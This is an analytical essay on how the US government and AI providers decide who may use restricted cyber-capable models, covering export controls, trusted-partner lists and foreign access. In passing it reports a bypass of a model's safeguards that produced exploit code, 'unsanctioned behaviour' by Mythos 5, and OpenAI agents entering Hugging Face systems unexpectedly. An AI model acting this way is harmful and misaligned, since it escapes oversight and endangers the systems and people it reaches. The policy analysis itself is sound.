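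Those results overstate what the public versions could do to a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The British cyber security agency also warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But Sol and Astra were tested under the same general conditions, and the jump between them took about two months. If open-weight models reached Astra's level 4 to 7 months after its release, they would do so between January and April 2027, though this is an extrapolation and not AISI's forecast. AISI says its estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps seen with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

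The argument against restriction is that once open-weight models catch up, an attacker can run one without applying to anyone. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, points out that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist clever prompts. Price is no obstacle either. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker V4-Pro. Once attackers have this alternative, restriction mostly affects people who follow the rules, which is what the security professionals in Fernholz's report complain about.

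O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that large companies can use the head start from early access to check their own systems, but that they depend on open-source projects whose maintainers have no corporate security budget. Those maintainers will have to deal with the consequences when equivalent models become widely available, whether or not they had early access.

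The claim that only defenders bear the burden is slightly overstated, because they can download open-weight models too. Defenders without access to the restricted model lose the difference in capability between it and the best open-weight model, which may be small for routine work but large for finding subtle flaws. Volunteers would also find it difficult to run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can handle, although Moonshot sells online access to it.

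The two arguments mostly apply at different points in a model's life. While a model is well ahead of anything an attacker can download, refusing 90 attackers may prevent enough harm to justify refusing 4,995 defenders. Once an open-weight model is just as good, the 90 attackers lose almost nothing by being refused, and the provider inconveniences the 4,995 defenders for very little benefit. The provider should therefore loosen restrictions as each model ages, and regularly compare the model with the best open-weight models on the restricted tasks.

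OpenAI already gives Blue users looser safeguards on several older models, and its help page says it is working to extend these to Astra. But at the end of November, people without approval still got the standard safeguards on GPT-5.5, which AISI had tested in April. If the lag of 4 to 7 months has held for that model, attackers can now download a model about as good, and OpenAI has little reason left to ask defenders for identification before loosening the safeguards.

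## How the US government came to decide who gets access

Until June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the users of their restricted models themselves. That month the US government intervened twice. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers whose names the company shared with officials. Neither intervention went through the review process that President Trump had ordered on 2 June, because officials were still designing it.

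It is harder to say how much the government decides today. Some of the evidence is in public documents, but much of it comes from anonymous sources whom the White House contradicts.

### Executive Order 14409

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. An earlier draft of the Trump administration's AI order would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release. The AI industry and Trump advisers such as the investor David Sacks lobbied against the draft, and the final version allows up to 30 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

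The text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for developers who choose to take part:

1. The developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides this using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities.
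2. If the model counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as the time before public release. If the government took all 30 days and the public release came two weeks after the partner release, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did.

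Trump's order doesn't define a trusted partner. It gives two purposes for early access (secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure) but no criteria for choosing between two hospitals or two software companies. In a separate section, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models "where appropriate". The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so an organisation left off the list can't sue under it.

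Trump also ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers refused to join. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray worried instead that companies could come to feel they had to accept the review period and the trusted partner tier. Events over the following weeks fit the law firm's prediction better.

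Sacks wrote that the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and would not apply to incremental new versions. People in the meetings he attended may well have understood it that way, but the text lets the agencies set the threshold.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts had led Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

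At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

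Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for something. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by another law firm, Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

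Both grounds depend on treating access to a model as an export. Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Texas asks Fable to fix a program. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to her counts as an export to Canada, even though nothing has crossed the border. But she receives only an answer, not the model's parameters, architecture or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has released the technology to her.

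*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch". BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could acquire some of the technology through distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. The laboratory would never need to see the parameters. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. A skilled person can sometimes do that, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the running version inside the United States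 as an export. The comparison is good, although distilling a model may be more practical than reconstructing a large program.

The breadth of the restriction is also hard to justify. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

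### Whether the bypass was dangerous

Anthropic also disputed the technical case. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

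Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said they didn't need to.

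Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company changed them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That doesn't strictly contradict Kessler, because strong safeguards can still have a hole. But the finding makes it harder to see why a narrow hole justified withdrawing the model from everyone without warning. On the night of the suspension, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every frontier provider.

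The administration, however, maintained that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### How access came back

Commerce relaxed the restriction in two stages, and Anthropic needed another day to turn Fable back on, so some accounts list the episode as 18 days long and others as 19.

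| Date | What changed | Days after 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the requirement for both models | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 for users worldwide | 19 |

The export controls lasted 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and ordinary customers were without Fable for 19 days.

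Lutnick's 26 June letter is the strongest evidence that the government has chosen individual customers. He attached a list, Annex A, of the organisations that could use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change it "at any time". Anthropic described the listed organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Everyone else still needed a licence, including Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners.

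Anthropic made concessions during the negotiations. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and to supply staff and computing power for government testing.

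It also proposed a common scale for judging bypasses and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find out about it. Amazon's bypass would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. If the scale had existed in June, Commerce would have had a better standard to apply than its own unpublished judgement.

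Lifting the controls settled this case but did not change the legal theory behind them. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical limits that apply to every developer. Companies would then know in advance which models might fall under the control.

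### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

The government turned to OpenAI before Anthropic's dispute was over. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios relied on one unnamed source, but OpenAI confirmed the request the next day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a preview, at the government's request, for "a small group of trusted partners" whose participation the company had shared with the government.

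Other accounts suggest that OpenAI needed officials to agree to its customers, although "shared" could mean that it only told them who the customers were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which relayed reporting by The Information. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI described a process in which it supplied names and the government gave feedback. That feedback amounted to approval if an official's objection was enough to keep a customer out.

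OpenAI cited no law that required any of this. It linked the preview to Trump's executive order, but the order's framework didn't exist yet and couldn't have been compulsory even if it had, so OpenAI was formally free to refuse.

OpenAI had good reason to comply, because a company that turns down the voluntary process risks a compulsory one. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models with a letter that took effect immediately. The Decoder reported that Lutnick also phoned Altman after OpenAI had briefed other senior officials on its plans. Kessler later told the House committee that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models, and that developers now knew it could use them on anyone who ignored the route in the executive order.

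Cooperation was also much less disruptive. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, from 26 June to 9 July, and delayed a product the public didn't yet have. Anthropic had to take Fable away from people already using it.

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official disputed this account in a statement that Axios added to *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary.

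Both accounts may be accurate in a narrow sense, if the White House issued no formal permission and OpenAI waited until officials had stopped objecting. But the statement describes the preview poorly, since OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, overstates the evidence when it treats the "green light" as formalising government approval of new models, because Axios had one source for the "green light" and cited no written approval.

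### Gold Eagle

Reports emerged a week later that the government had gone further and taken control of the companies' own access programmes. The reports centred on Gold Eagle, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched in mid-July under a separate section of the executive order.

Gold Eagle's official role is to help confirm the software flaws that companies and agencies report to it, decide which matter most and get fixes to the people who need them. It is also meant to reduce duplicated scanning, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). If three banks use AI to scan the same open-source library, for example, its maintainer could receive one report of a flaw instead of three. That would help the maintainers who had asked Anthropic to slow down. The announcement doesn't mention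 approving anyone's access to a model.

CNBC's sources described a larger role for Gold Eagle. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two unnamed people said the administration was now deciding which companies could use the latest models. According to the summary in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the government would have to approve the lists of Glasswing and Daybreak participants, and Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of that approval. A White House official again replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that participation is voluntary.

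The strong version of this report is open to doubt. The executive order puts the clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners in different sections, and it gives the clearinghouse no power over access. The companies' later practice also doesn't look like complete government control. Both have since published application procedures in which the company decides, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications to its lowest cyber tier within two days, which would leave little time for a federal review.

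The same procedures show that Anthropic involves the government in reviewing applications for its most sensitive cyber tier, and did so when it enrolled its first biologists. Officials seem to have the most influence over access for the few users whose mistakes could do the most damage.

The evidence for each claim looks like this:

| Claim | Documents | Company and White House statements | Anonymous or leaked accounts |
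|---|---|---|---|
| The government chose who could use Mythos 5 in late June | Lutnick's letter lists them | Anthropic confirmed the approval | None needed |
| It approved the first GPT-5.6 customers | OpenAI's system card confirms the request and the sharing of participation | OpenAI described names and feedback | Altman's memo: approval for each customer |
| It cleared GPT-5.6 for public release | The executive order doesn't allow mandatory clearance | The White House denied it | One Axios source: a "green light" |
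| It approves Glasswing and Daybreak participants | The Gold Eagle announcement doesn't mention it | The White House denied giving approvals | Two CNBC sources: yes |

Axios and CNBC didn't name the officials who gave the White House's denials, so readers can't check what those officials knew about the meetings with OpenAI.

### The August framework and the trusted partner list

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. On 4 August, officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and told them the White House wouldn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

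The framework's known contents come from unnamed people who talked to reporters. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. While the government reviews a model, the developer would restrict its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, which makes sense because an early version's safeguards may differ from the ones customers eventually get.

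The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The thresholds and the trusted partner list remained secret. Only participants can read the framework, and in early September a coalition from the left and right was still asking for it to be published, Stan reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

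Companies on the trusted partner list can use a new model before the public can. A provider's approval for Daybreak Red or one of Anthropic's cyber tiers is separate, and gives a company looser safeguards, which it may keep long after the model's launch. A bank with Daybreak Red access might therefore still have to wait for the public release of the next general model.

Companies have had trouble finding out how to get onto the list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the list outside the administration and described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". OpenAI's published factors are vague, but an applicant can read them, fill in a form and receive an answer. The government has published no equivalent for its list.

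The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require the rules for choosing partners to be secret. There is a plausible reason to classify the benchmarking, because an adversary might use a detailed test of hacking ability to learn what the NSA considers dangerous. But whether a hospital group qualifies has little to do with how the NSA measures a model.

### The case for review and the charge of informal licensing

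Part of the national security case for government involvement is that intelligence agencies may know which foreign groups are trying to obtain a model and which systems they plan to attack. A provider can test whether its model writes exploits, but it can't know those things. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to judge its own safeguards generously. DW reported that US officials worry the models' ability to find software flaws could help foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China. A review before release gives officials a chance to find a problem while few people have the model.

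Anthropic accepts much of this. Even on the night it suspended Fable, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it used a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the June directive met none of those conditions.

Altman objected to making the preview permanent. He told staff that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI also said publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it withholds the best tools. It accepted the delay as the quickest way to a broad release and said it would work with the administration on a "repeatable process". The objection was fairly mild, since OpenAI opposed having officials review its customers one at a time but didn't dispute that the government should see new models early.

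In Roytburg and Nolan's article, Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and later criticized it, argues that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, says in the same article that the government is "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing ...".

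Iwry's description fits Anthropic's case closely, since Commerce used rules written for exports to control access to a service. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the government invoked no legal authority there. Ball's description fits both cases. Within one month, the government restricted one company's models by legal order and another's by request, and it published no standard that a third company could use to predict how it would be treated.

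An ordinary licensing regime would at least have written criteria and some way to appeal. Without them, officials could favour one company over another and nobody could prove it. Members of both parties raised related worries at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

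His answer has some force, because officials may need to act within days, and a rule that takes a year to write could be out of date before it applies. The need for speed is an argument for emergency powers with a deadline and a later review, but it doesn't explain why the government still had no published rule for choosing partners months after the emergency had passed.

Sacks criticized the restrictions on different grounds, arguing that foreign developers won't follow American rules. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, on the day of CNBC's report, he wrote: "This is how you lose the AI race." His argument is a serious objection to long delays. But the British government's testers estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in cybersecurity, and a 13-day preview would use up only a small part of that gap.

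### Where matters stand in December 2026

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control and auditing, including strong internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they keep to their intended goals, according to ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, CNA (2026) reported, citing the White House's statement. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did at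 Hugging Face.

The accord's reported commitments deal with how a company monitors its own models, and none concerns customers. A company could meet every deadline without changing who gets access to its models or disclosing how the government chooses trusted partners.

It is unclear whether the trusted partner list still operates. The Information's report, from early September at the latest, appears to be the most recent public account. The executive order that provides for the list has no expiry date, and the White House hasn't said it has dropped the idea. But there is no public record of officials using the list for a particular model this autumn.

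The White House may be gaining influence over the government's AI testing. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on unnamed sources, who raised concerns about the centre's independence. Kessler had pointed to the same centre when Congress asked who assessed the risks of Fable. If its staff report to the White House, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a future restriction is based on a technical finding or a political decision.

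## Which countries get access

The June directive excluded citizens of both allied and hostile countries. It is no longer in force, but a foreign applicant can still be unable to get access to a restricted model for reasons unrelated to their security work. The provider may not offer the service in their region or may have chosen partners elsewhere, and the US government can still intervene.

### Who sets the limits

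| What can exclude a foreign applicant | Who decides | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Supported regions | The provider | OpenAI's statement that limits exist, without a list of places |
| Identity checks | The provider | The documents it accepts, but little about how it judges them |
| Choice of foreign partners | The provider, which in Anthropic's case consulted the US government | The number of countries |
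| Export controls | The Commerce Department | The law, but not the test that Commerce applied to Anthropic |
| Informal requests to providers | The White House | Press reports |

OpenAI tells applicants that Daybreak "isn't available in every region" and that it may add more regions, but its notice doesn't name the regions. OpenAI links the limit to its identity-verification and eligibility requirements, so it may be unable to check documents from some countries, or it may not want customers there. Applicants in an excluded region can't tell which reason applies, and more evidence won't help because OpenAI says it can't approve their accounts.

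Where a model runs is a separate question from which countries' users can access it. GPT-6.1 Terra, for instance, doesn't support "inference residency" (processing requests inside the country) in the United Arab Emirates, but OpenAI says this doesn't restrict access by users' location. A company in Dubai could therefore be eligible for Terra but have to let its requests be processed abroad.

Anthropic's identity check looks open to foreigners. Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from individuals, and asks organisations for a business registration number. A testing firm can support its application for Red Team Access with an accreditation from CHECK, a British scheme. But a driving licence doesn't show nationality, so Anthropic couldn't have used its identity check to obey the June directive by excluding only foreigners.

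Foreign operators of critical systems have a further problem with Anthropic's Specialized Access tier. The US government helps review every application, so they would have to disclose their plans to a foreign government. A German grid company, for example, would have to show that it is allowed to test the grid and describe the work it can't do in a lower tier. A grid company in Texas would disclose the same information to its own government.

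On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 had become available to verified security teams in the US public sector on AWS GovCloud (US), part of Amazon's cloud service. It is the first cloud region where approved customers can use Mythos for work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting military technology.

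### Anthropic's foreign partners

In April, Britain's AISI was the only recipient of Anthropic's Mythos Preview outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to more than 15 countries, which it didn't name.

The Financial Times named them from an unnamed source, as Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* relayed. The list has 15 countries besides the United States:

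- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance
- France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden
- India, Japan and South Korea

TechCrunch, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, described the recipients as being in "countries friendly to the U.S." Anthropic hasn't published this as a rule, but it fits what a source close to the company said in April. According to The Indian Express' *Risk posed by Mythos*, the source said people within Anthropic believed "allied democracies" needed access to defensive capabilities. "Allied" must be meant loosely, since neither Switzerland nor India has a defence treaty with the United States.

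None of the named countries is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia. The list may be incomplete, and Anthropic said in June that it intended to expand its geographical reach "much further". Even so, a Brazilian bank couldn't tell whether Anthropic excludes Brazil, hasn't expanded there yet, or considers the bank too small.

Anthropic announced the expansion only ten days before the directive arrived, and each new partner had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access, so some probably had no access to lose.

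### Britain and the European Union

Britain was the first foreign country to get access and later lost some of it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left Britain's AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. Only vetted American organisations received Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody confirmed this. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

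Later that month, journalists reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the United States had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the White House had changed its mind.

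The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He didn't name every model, so Mythos 5.1 may not have been among them. OpenAI's cooperation is easier to verify, because AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra.

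The European Union had to negotiate much longer. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after a meeting in San Francisco the week before. Info.sk reported that the two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access Anthropic would get to EU systems.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 on 10 September, 101 days later, but not to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days before. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, attributed the delay to disputes over the type and scope of access and to the American restrictions. The formal restrictions covered only 18 of those days. Bloomberg added that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even after the administration had eased the restrictions. ENISA was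 also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Reuters reported in April that Anthropic aimed to extend access to banks in Britain and the rest of Europe. Several US banks already had access by then. Anthropic added organisations in June but didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any European banks were among them.

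### Japan and India

Japan's three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, asked the US government for access to Mythos. Their officials met the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo on 12 May, and the American side signalled that it would look favourably on the request, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. The Japanese government had also asked Washington to agree. The meeting took place a month before the export controls, when only Anthropic had formal authority to choose partners.

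A source told Reuters the next day that the banks would have Mythos in about two weeks (CNA's *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*). In August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reported that Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic to deploy frontier models. The request therefore probably succeeded, but neither report proves that all three banks have Mythos.

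India waited longer, and some reports about its access contradict each other. By 29 April it was negotiating with the US administration to get Mythos for Indian companies, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. On 7 June The Indian Express reported that four government bodies, including the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), were understood to have already received it.

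That report seems to have been premature. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (IANS, 2026) reports that India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said on 13 July that talks with the US authorities and Anthropic were still going on. It describes US export restrictions as the main remaining obstacle, although the Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Mythos 5 two weeks earlier. Either other US restrictions still blocked access, or Anthropic was being more cautious abroad than the law required.

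India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Mythos by November, about seven months after Anthropic announced the model. A senior official told The Indian Express that the agency was running only small, controlled experiments (*Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*). The agency was reluctant to expose large amounts of sensitive government data to a model on another organization's servers.

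### Testing a model and using it for defence

These governments and banks didn't all want access for the same purpose. A testing body tries to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, usually on practice systems, while a defender runs the model on real software to find flaws that need fixing.

| Recipient | First access | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | April | Testing |
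| Japan's three largest banks | Expected in late May, not confirmed | Defending their own systems |
| Glasswing partners abroad | From June | Finding and fixing flaws in their own software |
| ENISA | September | Testing |
| CERT-In | By November | Small experiments in finding flaws |

Britain had access to Mythos Preview in April, but apparently only for testing. AISI could measure how well the model attacked a simulated company, but a British hospital couldn't use it to check its own network. The hospital could use AISI's results to judge how serious the threat was and plan for it, but those results wouldn't fix any vulnerabilities.

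The law may help a government get testing access. RUSI points out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office request information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, including through independent experts it appoints. Those powers are published, unlike the threshold in Trump's executive order. However, RUSI adds that AI companies are reluctant to give a regulator access. The Act also doesn't entitle a European hospital or power company to use the model for its own defence.

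Defence also requires more trust in the provider than testing does, because a defender has to show the model real code, while AISI can test it on an invented company. CERT-In's worry is therefore reasonable even if Anthropic keeps every promise in its contract. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. That doesn't show that the agency can see other customers' data, but a foreign government would want to be sure it can't. Anthropic's plan to keep monitoring records on the customer's own systems would solve part of the problem, although the model would presumably still run elsewhere.

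Booz Allen's experience shows how much more a defender can do with full operational access. The American contractor, which took part in Anthropic's pilot, says one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with 138 code repositories in total, in 12 days, and that a review of that size used to take a larger team several months. CERT-In has a newer model than April's testers did, but it can't expect similar results from small datasets.

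### The case for putting allies first

If a provider can't serve every country at once, it has good reasons to start with allies. Its contract protects it better where courts will enforce it and police will help trace anyone who breaks it. OpenAI's indemnity, for example, would be of little use if the customer's government protected the customer. The reported foreign cases haven't tested this, because none reached a court. The ENISA talks show that even a friendly institution can take months to agree terms.

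Allies also face many of the same attackers, and the evidence on this point is better. AISI has published tests of American models, reported on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, and assessed Kimi K3 jointly with its American counterpart. When Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1, it lost an experienced outside check on the model. The request from Japan's banks also makes sense because a cyberattack on a large bank can quickly disrupt markets elsewhere.

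The third reason is diversion, meaning that an approved customer passes its access to someone the provider would have refused. An allied government is less likely to do this on purpose. But in April, when nearly all the partners were American, Bloomberg reported that a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview. If the report is right, limiting access almost entirely to American organisations didn't prevent a leak. An organisation's security probably matters at least as much as its nationality.

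The US government hasn't applied this distinction consistently. The June directive made no exception for allies, and in September the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from the British government's testers.

### The case against

Countries share most of their important software. A hospital in Nairobi may use the same browser and operating system as one in London, so leaving Kenya's defenders without the model can put other countries at risk too. Attackers can take over poorly protected computers in one country and use them to attack another.

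Exclusion also does less harm when a country uses the same software as countries with access. The flaws that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview are gone for everyone who has updated Firefox, in any country. An excluded country loses most where its software or settings are its own, such as a system that only its banks use or a power network with an unusual setup. India's concerns about banking, telecoms and power are largely about systems like these, which patches from partners abroad will do little to protect.

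The second objection is that foreign users depend on decisions made in Washington, and the reported cases strongly support it. Twice in four months, American officials reportedly cut off or delayed access for people in allied countries, first by a legal order and then by an unpublished request. Both restrictions ended fairly quickly. A testing institute can catch up after a few weeks, but a company that loses its main security tool during an attack may not recover so easily. Narayan was confident about Britain's access but said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

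RUSI argues that restrictions will also push other countries towards their own models or open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. It points to plans for a "fully sovereign" British model involving BAE Systems and other companies, and to Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. The trend is real, but how much of it the restrictions caused is unclear. Another of RUSI's examples, Latam-GPT in Latin America, dates from February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

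India is a better test because it was waiting for access. CERT-In set up a "war room" with alternative models, which officials said gave 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, though it is unclear what that percentage measures. India kept asking for Mythos, so the substitutes look like a stopgap rather than a change of allegiance. However, getting access didn't remove the agency's worry about putting sensitive data on an outside company's servers. An open-weight model that CERT-In could run on its own computers would avoid that problem, even if it found fewer flaws.

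## Whether restricted access favours large and established companies

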